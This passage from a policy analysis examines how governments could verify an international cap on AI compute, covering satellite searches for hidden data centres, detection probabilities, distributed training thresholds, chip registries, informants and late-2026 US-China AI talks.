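Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody was hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state tries to hide its sites, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think concealing one of 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that the 10,000 figure is based on a single study of public information, that researchers have hardly examined concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

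The site detection probability is the chance that a given hidden facility comes to light within a given time. Even a low probability can expose a state that has many sites. Suppose a state hides 600,000 H100e in 60 sites of 10,000 each, and each site has a 5% chance of discovery within a year, independently of the others. Then

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

If each site has a 1% chance of discovery, the result is only 45%.

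The state can also choose the size of its sites. The next table shows how likely searchers must be to find each site to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Sites holding 600,000 H100e in total | Probability needed for each site |
|---|---|
| 6 sites of 100,000 | 39% |
| 60 sites of 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 600 sites of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 6,000 sites of 100 | 0.05% |

Splitting the stock into more sites helps the state only if the probability of detecting each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. Moving from 60 sites to 600 would help if each smaller site was less than a tenth as likely to be detected. That is quite plausible for satellite images, since the smaller sites would not have cooling towers. It is less plausible for informants, because 600 sites need more builders, technicians and guards than 60.

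A search also has to succeed in time. Running together at full efficiency, 600,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 48 days. If each site had a 5% chance of being found per year, searchers would have a one in three chance of finding at least one of the 60 sites in those 48 days. Their chances would improve if they could also spot the sites during the months or years that the state spent building and filling them.

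The calculation overstates the chance of success because the sites' chances of discovery are linked. The same agency would probably choose all the locations, and if its precautions worked at one site, they would probably work at the others. For example, the precautions might be equally likely to hide every site completely or to leave each with a 10% chance of discovery. Each site's average chance of discovery would still be 5%, but the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to 50%.

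These links can also help the searchers. After finding one site, analysts would know what kind of building to look for and could investigate the contractors and electricity supply. They would be less likely to find at least one site than the simple calculation suggests, but if they found one, they would be more likely to find several.

Finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e proves that the state broke its promise to declare its chips, but it does not reveal the state's total. The cluster might be the only one. If each site had a 5% chance of being detected, one discovery would suggest about 20 sites, or 200,000 H100e. At 1%, it would suggest 100 sites and a million H100e. The discovery does not show which probability is right.

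A search that finds nothing can put a limit on the total, but only under strong assumptions. If every hidden site has 10,000 H100e and an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that 59 sites all escape is just under 5%. Searchers who found nothing could say with 95% confidence that the state had fewer than 590,000 hidden H100e. If each site's chance of discovery were 1%, the limit would rise to about 3 million. Neither limit would cover smaller sites. The upper limit depends on the lowest plausible chance of detection, as it does for diverted chips.

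Governments can test part of their chance of finding a large cluster, which is difficult to do with smuggling. An agency could ask its analysts to find data centres whose locations it knows but has not told them. The result would show how well the analysts can search, but the agency would still not know how well a rival can hide its data centres.

### Training spread over many sites

Large clusters have been worth looking for because the largest training runs have needed them. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to it. In the simplest arrangement for training across several sites, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data and sends the resulting updates to the others. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the sites to share every update in full after every step.

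Researchers have found ways to train AI models across several sites while sharing much less data between them. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a Google DeepMind method that makes such training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. He points out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by monitoring large data centres, and that such methods break this assumption.

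Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To reduce the data sent during training, its developers shared changes to the parameters only once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. A full set of changes in 32-bit numbers would have been 288 gigabytes, which takes 38 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The compressed set was about 2 gigabytes and would take 16 seconds. But the developers trained only about 20 copies of the model at once, and leading models are much larger. Little evidence exists on how well the method works with thousands of copies.

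Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because few factories make them and because many data centres could act as one. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate, since a building with a large power supply may have nothing to do with AI.

However, tracking chips from the factory needs the other side's consent. Searching for sites has the advantage that a government can photograph another country from space without consent.

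*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers the extreme case of a network of very small sites. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI requires monitoring of clusters above 16 H100e. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together over a network. The draft therefore already forbids secret training across many small sites. Violations would be hard to prove, because an evader could keep each site below 16 H100e and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of anything larger.

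MIRI reviewed the research on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work at a larger scale than anyone has tried. It then added a second threshold to the draft, which now also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

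Memory matters because each site must hold the model, or its share of it, along with the data needed to update it. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for roughly 80 billion parameters. The old definition limited only computing power, so an evader could have much more memory by choosing suitable chips. Nvidia's H20, for example, has 96 gigabytes but counts as only 0.15 H100e. A site could have had 106 H20s, with over 10,000 gigabytes of memory, and stayed below 16 H100e. Under the new definition, it can have only 13 H20s.

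A secret network of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that a state could hide this from whistleblowers, inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. That seems plausible, although the number of sites comes from a simulation that extends published results well beyond the sizes researchers have tested. Finding one site would prove little, since 13 chips in an office would be legal on their own. Inspectors would need evidence of a link to other sites, and MIRI accepts that the evader could make such evidence hard to find.

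The first safeguard MIRI lists is that governments would locate and start tracking nearly all existing chips when the agreement began. The main protection against very small sites is therefore a good count of chips. Satellite searches would contribute almost nothing, because a building with 13 chips looks like any other.

### Using a count and a search together

A count and a search limit a state more when analysts use both. Suppose a count shows that no more than 600,000 H100e can be hidden, and a search is good enough to find any site above 10,000. The count alone would allow one secret cluster of 600,000 H100e. The search alone would allow 200 sites of 9,000, or 1.8 million in all. Together they rule out both. A state that wanted to use its entire hidden stock would need at least

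number of hidden sites = hidden stock ÷ largest site that searchers could miss

which is 60 sites in this case. The state would have to supply power to all of them and keep every one secret.

To complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, a state would need about 290,000 H100e, or at least 29 sites of 10,000 each. If each site had an independent 5% chance of being discovered, searchers would have a 77% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, that chance would fall to 25%. The state would need more chips than this, and probably more sites, because training over long distances wastes some of the chips' capacity.

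This reasoning depends on a fairly precise count. With 3.36 million H100e still without a listed owner, a state could have hundreds of sites that searchers would be unlikely to find, and losing several might not stop its project.

A search for large clusters can also reveal errors in the chip count, because analysts can partly check the number of chips a company reports against the power capacity of its buildings. If a company claimed 300,000 H100s but its known sites could power only 200,000, analysts would have to ask where the rest were. Capacity estimates from photographs are too rough to catch small discrepancies, as the range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus shows, but they could expose a company that had resold most of its chips.

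Purchase records can narrow the search for large clusters, since a delivery address is a much better lead than a list of a million buildings. If inspectors enter a hidden site, the serial numbers on its chips may identify the seller, whose other customers may also have hidden sites. *Introducing Plan A* relies on a similar combination for its estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

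How long governments have to keep searching depends on whether the state can still obtain new chips secretly. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement brought every new chip under control, governments would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. If smuggling or secret production continued, the state could keep filling new sites, and even a thorough search would be out of date a year later.

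Neither method works for very small amounts of compute. The 290 H100e that could exceed the strictest proposed training limit in 100 days are too few to show up in a count. They would fit in three shipping containers and use about as much electricity as a few supermarkets, and no satellite could distinguish them from ordinary equipment.

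## What procurement intelligence could check under an agreement

An agreement would probably require each state to declare its compute. Its rival could then look for evidence that the declared figure is false, instead of estimating the total from scratch. In Baker and colleagues' verification plan, organisations first declare which large clusters they own and how they use them, and the other side then checks that the declarations are accurate and complete. Procurement intelligence helps mainly with checking completeness, because a purchase that matches no declared chips suggests that the declaration left some out.

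States may be more willing to declare how many chips they have than what they run on them. Knowing where a data centre is doesn't let a rival copy the AI models in it. The rival could use the location to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Testing a declared total

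Suppose a state has 1.9 million H100e but declares only 1.5 million. It is hiding 400,000, about a fifth of its stock and enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 73 days. If its rival estimates the stock at 1.5 to 2.8 million, the declared figure is at the bottom of the range. The rival's analysts would find it suspiciously low, but it could be true by their own estimate. The state could reply that they had overestimated smuggling.

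Plan A expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. If the state hid the other 1.5% of an estimated 1.9 million H100e, it would have 28,500 undeclared H100e. The bottom of the range is now 400,000 below the central estimate, so the error would have to shrink by a factor of 14 before a gap of 28,500 could put the declaration outside the range. Even then, the rival would notice the gap only about half the time, because its central estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve, the rival would need an error 28 times smaller than today's to notice the gap 19 times out of 20 while wrongly accusing an honest state no more than once in 20.

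Better figures for legal imports and domestic production would not achieve this, because the range comes entirely from smuggled chips. Subtracting other countries' chips from world production would work only if the figures were extremely precise, since 28,500 H100e is 0.14% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's bookkeeping mistake over Oracle's chips was 35 times as large.

### Testing a list of chips

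A list of individual chips is much easier to test than a total. If the rival can show that one chip is in the country but not on the list, it has shown that the list is incomplete, without needing to know the total. Baker and colleagues don't consider a registry of this kind essential, but they say it would make verification easier.

For example, the rival might know the serial numbers of some chips that reached the state. If the state left a fraction *h* of its chips off the list at random, the chance that at least one of *n* known chips is missing from it is

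1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If a state left 1.5% of its chips off its declared list, checking the serial numbers of 200 randomly chosen chips against the list would have a 95% chance of exposing the omission. That is a modest requirement compared with improving the estimate 28-fold.

The weakness is that a cheating state would not hide chips at random. It would list every chip that its rival might know about, including those in published indictments, and hide chips from suppliers whom nobody had caught. All 200 known chips might then appear on the list. The test works only if the state can't guess which purchases its rival has discovered, so secret intelligence would be worth more than evidence already used in court.

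Inspectors could also choose chips at random from the manufacturers' records and ask the recorded owners to produce them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking samples this way from the factory until the owner destroys the chip. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as an owner scrapping them without keeping the paperwork. If 1% of chips normally go missing for such reasons, inspectors would need to check about 800 to reliably distinguish that rate from 2.5%, which is manageable even with a stock of more than a million.

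### False alarms and secret sources

If a test wrongly accuses an honest state one time in 20 and the parties repeat it every year for ten years, an honest state has a 40% chance of at least one false accusation, assuming each year's error is independent. If the error comes from a lasting mistake, such as assuming too low a detection rate, the rival might accuse the same honest state every year.

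The rival also has to consider how likely cheating was before the alarm. If 100 of 1,000 states were cheating, a test that caught half the cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest states would flag 50 cheats and 45 honest states. Only slightly more than half of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm should therefore prompt questions before punishment. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the rival first ask for an explanation and then investigate the specific concern. If doubts remain, the rival could demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, ask the state to pause some clusters or impose partial penalties. The agreement could also make refusing to cooperate a violation, because a refusal is much easier to prove than a hidden stock of chips.

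Asking a rival about a purchase can expose the source of the intelligence. If American officials asked China about a shipment that only the buyer and one broker knew of, China could work out who had talked. If they left out the details, China could deny the accusation and other countries could not judge who was right. Baker and colleagues list this difficulty for third parties as a disadvantage of national intelligence. They also note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, so an international body can act on such tips, but it would still need its own evidence to persuade its members.

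A state could protect a source by asking its rival about many chips at once. Suppose an informant reveals the serial numbers of 50 chips in China, and inspectors in other countries have already reported thousands of chips that their recorded owners can't produce. The United States could put all of them on one list and ask China to search its inventory for them. China would learn that the chips were missing, but not which ones an informant had seen. This would not protect a source who revealed the location of a secret building, because asking to enter the building would show that the United States knew about it.

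### What would narrow the range

Scher and Thiergart would begin with an inventory. Each state would report its chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips did not leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

An inventory raises only the bottom of the range. If inspectors counted 1.5 million H100e in China, the outside estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 million would still allow for up to 1.3 million more. To lower the top, inspectors would have to count the chips everywhere else and subtract them from world production. If they located 99% of the world's stock, about 200,000 H100e would be unaccounted for. That would be a far tighter limit on hidden foreign-made chips than the present 3.8 million, but still seven times the 28,500 in the example.

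Scher and Thiergart note that keeping AI chips concentrated in a few countries, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must take part for the system to work.

Smuggled chips make an honest inventory harder to obtain. If Chinese companies declared their smuggled chips by serial number, American prosecutors could trace the sellers. A company might therefore hide chips to protect its suppliers rather than to evade the cap. The parties might have to offer an amnesty for past smuggling, which would be unpopular with the officials who had spent years investigating it.

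*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing customs data with the declared data centres. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared sites needed, the surplus would suggest that it had undeclared sites. The paper also suggests that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. A state could try to evade these checks by making chips domestically or buying them through shell companies, and China is already doing both.

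Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern as a model for checking deliveries. Under this programme, the US State Department investigates buyers of American arms before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The alleged use of replica servers in the Supermicro case shows that inspectors who visit after delivery need to identify the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues recommend unique identifiers that are hard to fake.

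Chips could also report roughly where they are by replying to signals from servers in known places. The delay would limit how far away a chip could be, because signals can't travel faster than light. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could have another device reply from a false location. A hidden chip would not reply, which would show that it was missing but not where it was.

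Informants could report purchases that never appear in any record. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, because a government could block other ways of contacting them. Rewards would also help, and Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million in one case against the bank Merrill Lynch. Some of the best informants on chip purchases might be brokers, server makers or shippers outside the cheating state, because its rival could approach them without that state's consent.

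### How the proposals use national intelligence

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can use intelligence to check that a rival's declarations are correct and complete, which makes it harder for the rival to keep undeclared sites. But they don't expect intelligence to provide reliable information about what is running on the chips in every data centre. Verifying rules on computations would need the other side's cooperation and new equipment.

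The table compares their proposal with the others.

| Proposal | Role of national intelligence | Available soon | Needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | One of six layers, used to look for any kind of violation | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Secure chip features, network monitors and power sensors |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secondary to inspections and chip tracking | Opening reports and physical inspections | Most other methods, including secure location checks on chips |
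| Harack and colleagues | Checks whether declarations are complete | Chip tracking and monitoring through personnel | Checks on data centre computations, possible after about five years of serious effort |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, informants, and energy, customs and financial data | Methods that states already use in other fields | Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips |

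The proposals differ on how far an agreement could rely on information from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues think a full programme of either might be enough on its own, but say it is unclear how effective either would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie undetected. Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves.

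The number of accomplices depends on the kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, not including Microsoft's staff. A secret project on that scale would involve many people who could report it. Storing 28,500 H100e of undeclared chips in a warehouse would need far fewer people, at least until someone tried to use the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that automating AI research could reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

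They warn that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Perfect monitoring of every declared data centre would not help much if the state could run its forbidden project on undeclared chips. The technical methods in the table mostly apply to chips inspectors already know about, so the system would still rely on chip tracking, informants and intelligence to find the rest.

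The proposals agree that governments should track AI chips, but they are not independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each worked on both the report by Harack and colleagues and one of the others. No one has tried a full system, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent.

### New chips and old stock

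Inspectors can record a new chip at the factory before anyone can hide it. Existing chips could be anywhere, and their paperwork may be incomplete or false. Baker and colleagues call them a challenge, but they think inspectors could still confirm the locations and owners of many of them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. If inspectors monitored production at that rate and missed 1%, they would miss 8,800 H100e a year, and the total would take more than three years to reach 28,500. Without monitoring, Huawei would add about 73,000 H100e to the unverified stock every month. Starting inspections a few weeks late could therefore add more unverified compute than years of small errors afterwards.

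Harack and colleagues recommend that governments expand their tracking of AI chips and chipmaking equipment now, before any treaty, alone or with a few partners. A state that did so would have better records to compare with the first declaration under an agreement. Tracking within China would still need Beijing's consent, and Beijing might refuse as long as the same records could help the United States enforce its export controls.

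If inspectors can account for new chips, the old hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total as the declared stock grows. In the earlier example, the state declared 1.5 million H100e and hid 400,000, or 21% of its total. If declared compute doubled every year and the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall to 12% after one year, 6% after two and 1.6% after four. The share after four years would be about the same as if inspectors had found 98.5% of the state's chips at the start.

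This works only if the agreement lets declared compute grow. A fixed cap on the total would keep the hidden share near 21% until the old chips wore out. Even with growth, the protection is only against a secret project overtaking the legal ones. The 400,000 hidden H100e could still complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 73 days, however many chips the state had declared, and better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given AI capability forever. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread.

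### China's problem in checking the United States

China would have to check a much larger total. Google alone had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, more than twice the central estimate for all of China. But American companies can buy chips openly and have little reason to smuggle them. They also publish accounts and apply for building permits, so China could estimate much of their compute from public information.

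The US total is so large that even a small percentage error could still hide a dangerous amount of compute. If the United States had 15 million H100e, a 1.5% error would be 225,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 130 days. To notice as few as 28,500 hidden H100e, China would have to know the US total to within 0.2%. Epoch AI's estimate for one cloud company, CoreWeave, was unusually precise, but its range was 55,000 H100e wide even though CoreWeave had disclosed its capacity.

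American companies design most of the chips that China would have to count, so China would depend on sales records that the US government could order those companies to change. Google's TPUs would be even harder to count, because Google kept nearly all of the ones made through 2025, and no buyer has a second set of records for those. China could compare the American companies' records with those of TSMC in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea, but it might not trust those either. The United States would have the same difficulty with Huawei's records.

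A secret American project wouldn't need secret purchases. A company could buy 300,000 AI chips, declare every one and then let the government use them for a forbidden training run. Procurement intelligence would confirm that the declaration was correct. China would need to check how the company used the chips, which Harack and colleagues say isn't possible yet.

Some American-owned chips are in other countries, where inspectors would need the host government's permission. Under the US export rule of November 2026, sellers have to report some shipments of these chips to Washington, but not to Beijing. An agreement would have to specify whether the chips count towards the cap of the country that owns them, the country that hosts them or the country whose companies rent them. Without a common rule, both sides could leave the same chips out of their declarations.

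### US–China talks in late 2026

The two governments' talks on AI have so far been much less ambitious. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost the same except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were also meant to share good practices for testing advanced models and to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

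Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's account that they agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Bessent also said American companies needed to maintain their technological lead, which would be hard to combine with a cap on their compute. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for the two countries to jointly address AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Neither article mentions a compute cap.

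The incident channel may still require some of the same reporting arrangements as a chip declaration. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

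The dispute over chips makes even an exchange of sales records unlikely for now. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead with the November rule. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's summary of the meeting mentioned AI chips. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
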